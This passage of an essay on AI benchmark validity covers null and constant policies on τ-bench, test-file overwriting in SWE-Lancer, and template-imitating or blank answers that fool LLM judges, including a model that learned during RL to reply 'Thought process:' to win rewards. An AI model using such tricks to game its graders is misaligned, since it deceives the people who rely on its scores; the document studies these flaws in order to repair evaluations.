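Those conditions require choices, but the choices aren't necessarily arbitrary. In one of the grid experiments, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. The formula classes the triangle as a device if agents must keep a single goal throughout, but as an agent, with near certainty, if they may occasionally switch goals. There is good reason to prefer the description with switching, because it predicts the path far better than describing the triangle as a device or as an agent with a single goal.

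Some verdicts don't seem to change with the frame. If adaptation means that inputs influence outputs, the blank machine doesn't adapt, however we classify changes in behaviour, because its behaviour never changes. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a precise definition of a frame, and a formal proof, to later work. Speed is also relative to a frame, but physics has exact rules for converting it from one frame to another. Nobody has given such rules for agency. The argument does establish that a claim about agency should state the boundary, variables and goals it assumes.

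### One model with two scores

The boundary between a model and its scaffold matters in practice. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the games of ARC-AGI-3 with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, for $19,000.

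The harnesses differ in what they keep from one request to the next. The Standard harness lets the model choose notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning state, which outsiders can't read, and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work. Because it does both, the two scores don't show how much each feature contributed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that on the 167 test cases that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and was about 3.66 times as fast.

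If the agent is the model alone, the preserved reasoning is input from the environment, and neither percentage measures the agent by itself. The reasoning is part of the agent's memory if the agent also includes the scaffold, in which case the foundation tested two agents. Foster's definition requires a memory that persists across interactions, so whether something counts as an agent under it could depend on which boundary is used.

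Here too, the right score to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. To compare models, evaluators should keep the scaffold the same. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, so that score should be compared with Astra's 62.7%. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, had compared the 7.8% with the 99.9%. The 99.9% is the relevant score for finding out what OpenAI's model can do with the company's own context management.

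### From behaviour to structure

A system might pass every behavioural test without containing anything like a goal or a plan. Contributors to the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, have debated whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Block's lookup-table machine suggests that it doesn't. For a test of fixed length, a table could list what a planning agent would do after every possible sequence of observations, and a machine that looked up its responses in that table would behave identically to the agent.

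But this table, like Block's, soon becomes too large to build. The implication might therefore still hold for systems below a certain size, or for systems not built by copying a planner.

According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. The theorem counts this policy as the model, so even a policy that gives the same action in every state could count as a model of the world. This result is much weaker than the common interpretation, which is that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system.

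Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. They define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the chance of reaching state *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change over time, and every state can be reached from every other.
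- The agent sees the full state and chooses without randomness.
- The agent accepts goals made up of sequences of up to *n* steps, with *n* greater than 1, or choices between such sequences.
- For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

The agent's policy then determines an estimate *P̂* of each transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

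For *P* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the error is at most about 0.075. On goals of 1,001 steps, an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still encode the probability about as accurately.

In the proof, this information comes from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time, and the agent will press it 100 times. The agent can bet either that the door will open at most *k* times, by starting with action A, or that it will open more than *k* times, by starting with action B. When *k* is 20, a good agent starts with B, because more than 20 openings are very likely. When *k* is 90, it starts with A. An optimal agent switches at about *k* = 70, so an observer who sees only its first actions can estimate the probability as 0.7.

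A policy that always outputs a blank can't satisfy the conditions, because the possible goals include starting with some other action. A thermostat fails too, since it can't accept different goals. Even a thermostat that accepted different goals might not need a world model if those goals concerned only the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that when every goal concerns only the result of the next action, an optimal policy needn't reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

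They also tested a weaker condition in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every level of training, their agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem put no useful limit on the error. The average error of the recovered world model still fell at about the rate in the formula as the agent learned to handle longer goals. The result doesn't seem to depend on the agent being reliable at every goal, although one small artificial environment is limited evidence.

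*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. For random agents, the proof requires *δ* to be below one half. This limit makes sense because an agent that doesn't know which of two bets is better can toss a coin to choose one, play it well, and still succeed at least half as often as the best agent. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original statement requires.

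One objection is that the theorem's conditions already assume much of its conclusion. An agent that reliably picks the better of two bets on how often a door opens has, in effect, answered a question about that probability. The theorem is still useful because it puts an exact limit on the error without requiring access to the agent's inner workings. But most real environments are neither finite nor unchanging, and nobody has shown that a current language model meets the success condition across all the required goals.

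The theorem also leaves the debate about architecture open, because Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A lookup table that met the theorem's conditions would only retrieve stored actions, yet it would encode the same probabilities, and an observer could recover them with the same bets.

Transcripts can give more direct evidence of how a system works. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote the mechanics of unfamiliar games as compact logical rules in its own shorthand. This suggests that Astra built and used a model of each game, though what it wrote may not fully or accurately describe how it chose its moves.

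## Policies that do nothing or ignore the task

The blank machine counted as fully goal-directed when its goal was to leave a booking unchanged. In 19 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the scorer checks only that the database is unchanged, so an agent that returns nothing scores 38%.

### How inaction passes 19 airline tasks

The company Sierra released τ-bench in 2024 to test customer-service agents in conversations that last several turns. A language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools for searching and changing the airline's database. When the conversation ends, the scorer works as follows:

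1. Each task comes with a list of the changes that a correct agent would make. The scorer loads a fresh copy of the starting database and makes those changes, which gives the expected database.
2. The scorer compares the expected database with the one the agent left behind. If they differ, the agent fails.
3. Some tasks also list text that the customer needs to receive, such as a price. The scorer searches the agent's messages for it, and the agent fails if any of it is missing.

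In one task, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the expected database is identical to the starting one. The task has no required text either, so a null agent passes, as it did on the forbidden requests in the hypothetical airline test.

Zhu and colleagues found that the null agent passes only 6% of the tasks in τ-bench's other domain, an online shop. They also tried a "spamming" agent that prints everything in the database. It passes every task that the null agent passes, plus a few where the required text is as short as "4" and is bound to appear in the printout. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the shop tasks. The spamming agent doesn't read the customer's request either, so the floor score of the airline tasks is at least 40%, not 38%.

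### Which agents the null agent beat

In their audit, Zhu and colleagues compare the null agent with one based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scored 35%. In a later talk, *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, co-author Kang (2025) names o4-mini-high as the model that the null agent beat, while the written summary of the talk names o3-mini. The audit supports only the claim about GPT-4o.

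On *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard that Princeton researchers maintain, whether the null agent beats a model can depend on which of the model's entries is used. The leaderboard has two entries for o4-mini High, at 56% and 18%, which probably differ in their scaffolds. The null agent's score of 38% falls between them. Of the leaderboard's 26 entries, 13 are below 38%, so the null agent would have placed 14th.

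The null agent's three-point lead over GPT-4o could easily have been reversed on another set of similar tasks, because a score near 35% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points. The leaderboard is better evidence, since half its entries score below the null agent's 38%, and the lowest scores 10%. But an agent that scores far below 38% may still be much better at airline work than a program that does nothing, because the two can pass different tasks.

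### Correcting a score for the floor

Call the 19 tasks that pass by inaction refusal tasks, and the other 31 action tasks. Two hypothetical agents, A and B, both pass 25 tasks:

| Agent | Refusal tasks passed (of 19) | Action tasks passed (of 31) | Score | Share of action tasks | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null agent | 19 | 0 | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| A | 19 | 6 | 50% | 19% | 19% |
| B | 10 | 15 | 50% | 48% | 19% |

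The last column uses a formula that test-makers have long applied to guessing in multiple-choice exams. If *s* is the score and *f* the floor, then

corrected score = (*s* − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

For both agents this is (0.50 − 0.38) / 0.62, or 19%. The formula puts the null agent at zero and a perfect agent at 100%, which makes scores easier to read. It also correctly gives the share of action tasks that agent A solves, but its figure for agent B is far too low.

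The reason is an assumption that holds in exams but not here. A student who doesn't know an answer guesses, and so picks up the floor score on the unknown questions for free. An agent that can't handle an airline request usually doesn't sit still. It may issue a refund that the rules forbid, and so fail a task that the null agent passes. Let *a* be the share of refusal tasks that an agent passes and *b* its share of action tasks. Its score is

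*s* = *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*,

and putting this into the formula gives

corrected score = *b* − (1 − *a*) × *f* / (1 − *f*).

The corrected score is the smallest value that *b* could have, because it assumes that the agent passed every refusal task. The largest value is *s* / (1 − *f*), which assumes that the agent passed none. GPT-4o, which scored 35%, could therefore have solved anywhere from none to 56% of the action tasks. The leaderboard's top agent, which scored 56%, could have solved anywhere from 29% to 90% of them.

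Reporting results separately for the two types of task removes this uncertainty and shows what kind of mistake each agent makes. If the refusal tasks have no required text, the only way to fail one is to change the database, so agent B must have made nine changes that it shouldn't have. Agent A made none, but it failed to handle 25 requests that it should have handled. An airline might reasonably prefer either agent, depending on what a wrong refund costs, but it couldn't tell them apart by their overall scores, which are both 50%.

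The refusal result can't be interpreted on its own, since the null agent gets 100% on it. Splitting the tasks also leaves fewer in each group, so Agent B's 48% on 31 tasks has a standard error of about 9 points, compared with 7 for its overall score. That seems acceptable, since a somewhat noisier estimate of the right quantity is more useful than a more precise estimate of a mixture.

### What the audit found elsewhere

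τ-bench was one of ten benchmarks in Zhu and colleagues' audit. They began with 17 tests of agents that leading AI developers had used between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won academic awards. From published advice, known faults and their own experience they drew up a checklist of 43 items. Ten of these concern task validity (whether success requires the target capability), 20 concern outcome validity (whether the scorer recognises success), and 13 concern reporting.

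Several items concern policies that ignore the task. The expected final state should be complex enough that trivial changes don't produce it. A scorer that searches for text should not reward an agent for listing every possible answer, and the answer should be hard to guess. Evaluators should also look for outliers in trial runs, such as agents that pass only the difficult tasks, because these may indicate a shortcut.

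Seven of the ten benchmarks failed at least one check of task validity, seven failed at least one of outcome validity, and none met every standard of reporting. These counts mix serious faults with minor ones. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, fails on task validity only because its prompt doesn't state the versions of tools such as Python. The measured effects say more:

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Fault | Effect |
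|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair software | The tests miss some faulty repairs | 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions are wrong |
| SWE-Lancer | Do freelance programming jobs | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Write fast programs for graphics chips | The random test inputs miss many bugs | Scores about 31 points too high |
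| WebArena | Use websites | The scorer accepts irrelevant text, and its judge model accepts some wrong or empty answers | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | Websites changed, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser | One agent's score on those tasks 28 points too low |

An agent that does nothing also passes tasks in WebArena, though only 4.4% of them. Some of the benchmark's questions have no answer, and the expected reply to these is "N/A". The judge model accepts an empty reply as equivalent.

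In KernelBench, the program under test can be a constant policy. One task is to compute relu(*x* − 2), where relu returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the test inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, *x* − 2 is always negative, so a program that ignores *x* and returns 0 passes. Another task is to average the *n* outputs of softmax, which always add up to 1, so the answer is 1/*n* whatever the input. The 31 points in the table come from different bugs, mainly in how programs handle memory and the shape of their inputs, but the tests miss them for a similar reason, which is that they don't vary the conditions that would expose them.

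Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a test in which agents attack web applications. In one type of attack, the agent sends the database a SLEEP command, which makes it pause, and infers hidden data from the delay. The scorer looked for the word SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never ran the command. This flaw inflated scores by 32.5 points.

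The audit classifies its best-known example inconsistently. Its main text uses the null agent's 38% to illustrate a failure of task validity, but in the detailed assessment τ-bench passes all ten checks of task validity, and the fault appears under outcome validity. Either label is defensible, depending on what the task is. If the task is to leave the booking alone, the null agent has completed it and the task is badly chosen. If the task is to handle the customer's request correctly, the null agent has not completed it and the scorer is wrong to pass it. The second reading is more useful for repairing the test, because the repair is then to change the scorer and keep the refusal tasks.

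### Later versions of τ-bench

The Princeton researchers also looked for ordinary mistakes in the airline tasks. According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems. Some require the agent to cancel flights that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel, so an agent that correctly refuses fails. Others contain wrong passenger details, ambiguous instructions or dates in the past. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the remaining 26 tasks, on which 13 agents scored between 32.1% and 83.1%.

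The reasons given for removing tasks don't include that an agent could pass them by doing nothing. The 26 tasks could include all 19 refusal tasks or none of them, so the null agent could score anywhere from 0% to 73%. Correcting the answer keys was worth doing, but the baseline score will be unknown until somebody runs the null agent again.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, June 2025), Sierra's own successor, kept the airline and shop domains and added one for telephone support, in which the customer can also act. In a typical task, the customer has no mobile service because the phone is in airplane mode, and the agent has to find this out and ask the customer to turn airplane mode off. A program builds each task from small faults with known fixes, then checks that the problem remains until all the fixes have been made. A null agent fixes nothing, and the simulated customer is supposed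 to act only on the agent's requests, so it should score zero in this domain.

This repair is thorough, but it works by leaving out tasks that the agent should refuse. Every telephone task has a fix, so an agent that never refuses isn't penalized. The check also doesn't cover constant policies. A fixed script that takes every customer through the same settings might solve some of the simpler tasks, although it couldn't make changes that require the customer's account number.

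For the airline and shop domains, Barres and colleagues kept the original checks of the database and required text. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), which evaluates its method on τ²-bench, describes the text check as confirming that the agent conveyed essential information, such as policy details. The null agent now fails a refusal task that lists such information, but still passes if the list is empty.

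In March 2026, Barres announced τ³-bench, which added tests of voice agents and of finding information in documents, along with corrections to tasks that users had contributed. It still includes the airline tasks, according to Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026), which has 375 tasks in four domains. Correcting a task lowers the score of an agent that always refuses only if the corrected task requires the agent to do or say something more than refuse.

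If the scorer only required the agent to tell the customer that it can't help, the floor would stay the same, because a constant policy that sent every customer "I'm sorry, our rules don't allow that" would pass all 19 refusal tasks. To lower the floor, the scorer would have to require the refusal to include something the agent can learn only by looking up the booking, such as the type of ticket, and fail an agent that lists every type.

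Another repair is to pair each forbidden request with one that has the same message but a ticket that permits the refund. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing, always refuses or always pays scores zero. An agent that reads the message but never checks the ticket also scores zero, unless it acts at random.

### Refusals and "no comment"

Constant refusal was already a problem in tests of chatbot harmlessness, which send the model dangerous requests and count how often it complies. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe how this affected training at Anthropic. Raters comparing an earlier model's answers had tended to reward evasive replies to harmful requests, and the model learned to be evasive. Bai and colleagues remark that an assistant that answered "I don't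 know" to everything would be harmless but useless. They told later raters to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were harmless.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest*, a benchmark for the opposite mistake. It has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of the safe prompts outright. The two groups need separate scores here as well, because a model that refused everything would get a combined score of 44% (200 of 450 prompts).

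TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "no comment" is always truthful, and a model that always gives this answer scores 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether each answer was informative. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but most of its truthful answers were uninformative, and only 21% of all its answers were both truthful and informative. The person they tested scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

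### Answering without the question

As with multiple-choice tests, a system can partly pass a test of natural language inference with some of the input hidden. In such a test, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence. It was right on about 67% of the items in SNLI, a widely used dataset for this task, where guessing would be right on about a third. Crowdworkers had written the second sentences, and they often used words such as "nobody" or "no" to write contradictions.

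The classifier reads half of each item, so its 67% isn't strictly a floor score, but evaluators can use it to see how much of the score a system can get without comparing the two sentences.

Questions about images had the same weakness. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017) reported that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". Answering "yes" to questions that began "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time, because people had mostly asked about things they could see in the picture. To fix this, Goyal and colleagues looked for a similar image with a different answer for each question. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer both times, so it can be right about at most one of the two.

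Such fixes also need checking. TruthfulQA also had a multiple-choice version, in which answering "no comment" does not help. Turner and Kurzeja (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a few simple rules about the answer choices could in theory pick the right one 79.6% of the time with the question hidden. The benchmark's makers responded with a new version that offers only two choices.

### Memorised Atari games

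Multi-step tests have a further weakness if nothing in them varies. The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games from the 1970s and 1980s, became a standard test of learning agents after 2013. It was originally deterministic, meaning that the same sequence of joystick moves always led to the same game. An agent could therefore search for a good sequence, store it, and replay it without looking at the screen. Engineers call this open-loop control, because the moves being replayed don't depend on what happens in the game.

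Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) illustrated the problem in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* with a program called the Brute, which searches for successful sequences of moves and ignores the screen when it plays. It could compete with agents that had learned to respond to the screen. To fix this, they used "sticky actions", which give the game a 25% chance at each step of ignoring the agent's new move and repeating the previous one.

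If a stored sequence contains 20 changes of move, each takes effect on time with probability 0.75, and all 20 do so with probability

0.75<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.003.

After the first late move, the stored sequence may no longer fit the game, whereas an agent that watches the screen can adjust. The Brute's scores fell sharply in the experiments with sticky actions.

Sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the player's previous move, have no effect on a policy that always makes the same move. In the game Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, holding the joystick up for the whole game scores points with or without sticky actions. In 2013, "The Arcade Learning Environment: An Evaluation Platform for General Agents" had already reported the scores of a random player and of the best single move in each game alongside its first results, which is close to what a floor score requires.

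### Running trivial policies before release

That practice takes little effort, but makers of agent benchmarks have mostly not followed it. Zhu and colleagues' checklist includes an item on whether a benchmark's makers report how trivial agents perform. Of the ten benchmarks they checked, only GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, met it, by reporting the results of a search engine. Because a search engine uses the question, none of the ten published a score for an agent that ignores the task.

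Each of the trivial policies in this table finds faults that others miss:

| Policy | How to run it | Example of what it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Null | Return nothing on every task | 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks |
| Random | Choose valid actions at random, over many runs | 5.8% on *AutoPILOT*, where the null agent won nothing |
| Constant | Try several fixed outputs, such as a refusal or a printout of the database, and keep the best | 40% on τ-bench's airline tasks |
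| Memorised sequence | Replay the actions from a successful run | Good scores in deterministic Atari games |
| Input-blind | Hide the question, or another essential part, from a capable model | 67% on SNLI |

The fixed outputs should suit the scorer. For example, if a judge model does the scoring, they should include text written to get a high score from it. Benchmark makers should run all of these policies before release, when they can still replace a task without making older scores incomparable. They should publish the best result as the floor, along with the null agent's score on each type of task. For a test with refusal tasks, this would show that the null agent scores 100% on those tasks and 0% on the others.

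A high floor isn't always a reason to change the test. Users of a multiple-choice exam with four options know to allow for its floor of at least 25%. But nobody had told τ-bench's users about its floor, so an agent that scored 35% looked as if it could do a third of an airline clerk's work.

A low floor doesn't rule out every degenerate policy. Nobody can try every fixed sequence of actions, so the published figure is only a lower bound on the true floor. The floor also doesn't account for policies that aren't constant but read only a little of the input. For example, an agent that refuses whenever a message contains the word "refund" could pass many refusal tasks without ever opening a booking.

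The null agent's score also can't be used to detect systems that have seen the answers. In December 2025, the Princeton researchers removed one agent from their leaderboard because its scaffold included examples taken from the test. The null agent's score did not change. In SWE-Lancer, a program that overwrites the test files can score 100%, even though one that submits nothing should fail because the software still has its bugs.

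The floor also can't show whether the scorer rejects correct work, as OSWorld's did after the websites it used changed. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking for this with an oracle solver, a program that carries out a known correct solution to every task. If the oracle fails a task, the task or its scorer is broken. Four of the ten benchmarks, including OSWorld, had no oracle solver. Running one only at release would not have caught OSWorld's problem, because the websites changed afterwards.

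## Constant answers that satisfy judge models

WebArena's judge model accepted an empty reply, and others have accepted a blank space as the solution to a mathematics problem. Another judge model rated a fixed, irrelevant text above a strong model's real answers on most of 805 requests.

### How a judge model scores

A judge model receives a template, which is a fixed prompt with the question and one or two answers filled in, and returns a verdict. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of 805 instructions, the judge compares the tested model's answer with one from a reference model and picks the better one. The tested model's score is its win rate. Arena-Hard-Auto makes the same comparison on 500 instructions. In MT-Bench, which has 80, the judge grades one answer at a time from 1 to 10.

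Evaluators use judge models because collecting enough human votes on a new model can take weeks. Their verdicts on ordinary answers are also fairly good. On a set of AlpacaEval comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human raters 69% of the time, compared with 66% for individual humans.

Judge models are vulnerable because they receive the template, the question and the answers as one continuous text. Only labels and punctuation mark where an answer ends and the evaluator's words resume, and the system being tested can write these too.

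### One response to every instruction

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave the first full demonstration that a constant policy could top these benchmarks. Their program returned the same text for every instruction. The results in this table used a version of GPT-4 as the judge.

| Measure | Best verified model, before October 2024 | Constant response | Constant response with an optimised opening |
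|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 51.3% | 59.5% | 76.9% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench, grade out of 10 | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

Zheng and colleagues first tried persuasive texts, such as one claiming to be accurate, relevant and complete, but these won less than 1% of comparisons. The response that succeeded imitated the layout of the template, so the judge apparently failed to distinguish it from the parts the evaluator had written. The judge then compared two invented blank answers instead of the real ones, and its bias towards one position decided the result. Zheng and colleagues designed the text to win in either position.

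The optimised opening came from a random search, which makes small changes and keeps those that raise the judge's probability of choosing the response. The search used instructions from a different, public dataset, so keeping the benchmark's own questions secret would not have prevented it.

With this judge, the floor score of AlpacaEval 2.0 is therefore at least 86.5%, far above the best verified model's score. There is no reason to correct other models' scores for this floor, though, because a model that answers the instructions honestly gains nothing from this weakness in the judge. In τ-bench, by contrast, an airline agent can get credit for doing nothing without trying to.

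Judges tend to prefer long answers, so AlpacaEval adjusts the win rate to remove that advantage. Because the constant response was short, the adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%. Style controls have a similar limitation. They correct for a judge that reads both answers and favors one style, so they can't help when the judge has mistaken something else for the answers.

Two more defences failed. One was to keep the real template private and publish only paraphrases. With Meta's Llama-3-8B as the judge, a response optimised on the paraphrases still reached a 92.1% length-controlled win rate on the real template. The other was to filter out text to which a language model assigns low probability. The filter's threshold had to be high enough to let through all of GPT-4's normal answers, and it also let through the response that scored 76.8%.

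The unoptimised response worked less often on weaker judges. It won only 2.9% of comparisons judged by Llama-3-8B and 0.4% of those judged by Llama-3-70B, possibly because these models are worse at following instructions, including fake ones. Using search to optimise the response for each judge raised the win rates to about 95%.

### Blank answers and stock phrases

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) tested judges that receive a question, a reference answer and a response, and return "yes" if the response matches the reference. The template for the general-purpose models included an instruction to return "no" if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

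Zhao and colleagues replaced every response with one of ten that contain no answer: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in four languages. Any "yes" from the judge model is therefore an error. The questions came from five datasets, three of them in mathematics, with between 933 and 6,000 questions each.

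| Judge | Accepts a blank space on MATH, a set of school competition problems | Average over all responses and datasets | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 92.4% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.0% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 29.0% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.8% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.7% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained for this task | 66.8% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
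| o1 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

With Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge, a null agent that submitted a blank space for every MATH problem would have scored 57.7%. The averages don't show such cases, because a judge can reject nearly all constant answers on one dataset and accept many on another. Claude 4 Sonnet's average was 0.7% on mixed-subject questions and 28.2% on problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition.

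The usual check on a judge, comparing its verdicts with those of humans, would have missed the fault. On 500 real answers, agreement with human markers was 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.90 for GPT-4o, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Real answers are rarely blank, so a judge can do well on them and still accept most blank answers.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves, then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the response. As evidence, they report that removing the question from the template cut Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On open-ended questions in NaturalReasoning, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Removing the question therefore works mostly in mathematics, where a judge can often compare two final answers without knowing the question.

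Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall error rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Models that learn to send blanks

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem while training Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5-72B supplying the rewards as judge. The smaller model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and by the end of training it replied "Thought Process:" to 94% of 5,000 new questions. The judge rated about 90% of its replies correct.

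Nobody designed this policy, unlike the constant response for AlpacaEval. The model only had to produce a stock opening by chance often enough for the rewards to reinforce it. Training turned a model that could solve some problems into one with a nearly constant policy.

To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it "no". The first sentence typically states what needs to be found without finding it. They added these examples to 160,000 existing ones and trained two new judges on the mixture, which didn't include the ten test responses. The smaller judge accepted the ten responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst. Its agreement with humans was 0.90, so it hadn't simply learned to reject more.

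Most of this improvement seems to come from ordinary training as a judge. An earlier judge, trained from the same Qwen2.5-7B model on only the original 160,000 examples, had an average error rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. Adding the truncated solutions mattered more in the worst case, where it reduced the error rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

### Newer judges and their repairs

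Later open models still accept the stock responses. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tried the same ten responses on several judges and counted a judge as failing a question if it said "yes" to at least one. Qwen3-30B failed on 79% to 98% of questions, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.3-70B on 33% to 99%. These rates are higher than an average over the ten responses would be. Li and colleagues didn't test commercial models, so we can't infer from their results how the strongest judges of 2026 would do.

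The same responses almost never worked on General-Verifier or on Omni-Judge, another specialised judge. On MATH, the two judges wrongly accepted them 0.00% and 0.01% of the time, although Zhao and colleagues had found that a blank space alone was accepted 66.8% and 49.4% of the time. The most likely explanation is a difference in templates or settings. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara et al., 2026) therefore defines a judge as the combination of model, template, scoring criteria and software, and treats any change to that combination as creating a new judge that needs its own tests.

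Removing text that resembles part of the template from answers helps some judges. Li and colleagues collected strings that drew false verdicts, then excluded those with special symbols, conversation markers or verdict words. The error rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4% for Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% for Qwen3-30B, which also accepted ordinary words. It accepted a single conversational opening word on 50% to 87% of the questions, depending on the dataset.

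A rule that rejects empty answers before they reach the judge is very easy to add. Usami and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two identical blank answers 80 times, and it declared a winner every time, although it called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts. The rule would eliminate this fault. It might also have delayed the collapses that Li and colleagues saw in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that 88% of the false "yes" verdicts in that training went to empty outputs. But the rule doesn't stop a model from learning to write "Thought process:" instead of leaving the answer blank.

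Retraining the judge on responses that had misled it gave better protection. With the original Qwen3-30B as judge, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH and 3 of 10 on GSM8K collapsed into answers that the judge wrongly accepted. None did with the retrained judge. However, Gupta and Joshi note that a fresh search still found strings that misled the retrained judge 8.75% to 31% of the time.

Another option is to change the form of the verdict. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge that chooses among "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so a non-answer has its own category and earns no reward. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the judge has to quote the passage that satisfies each criterion, and the answer loses credit if the quotation is missing or is only a heading. Regrading one model's answers with the stricter instructions cut its score from 0.83 to 0.42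 before the quotation rule was applied, so most of the effect came from the instructions. However, a judge can return correctly formatted verdicts that are empty, as one did in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) for more than 60% of items in Polish and more than 80% in Dutch.

Testing judges on null answers is worthwhile, but a judge can trivially pass such a test by calling every comparison a tie. Usami and colleagues gave 102 pairs of identical texts to two newer judge configurations, based on Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B, and neither ever preferred one copy. With strict instructions, Qwen2.5-32B still made no errors on identical texts, but it picked the better of two different answers only 59% of the time, compared with 82% under neutral instructions. A null test therefore needs a matching test on pairs where one answer is known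 to be better.

### Where a judge is the only practical scorer

Code can compare numbers or run a program, but it can't mark an essay or decide whether medical advice is complete. It is also unreliable for short answers that have many correct wordings. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rule-based checkers recognised 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science. The alternative to a judge model for these tasks is a human marker, who is too slow and expensive for training runs where every attempt must be marked.

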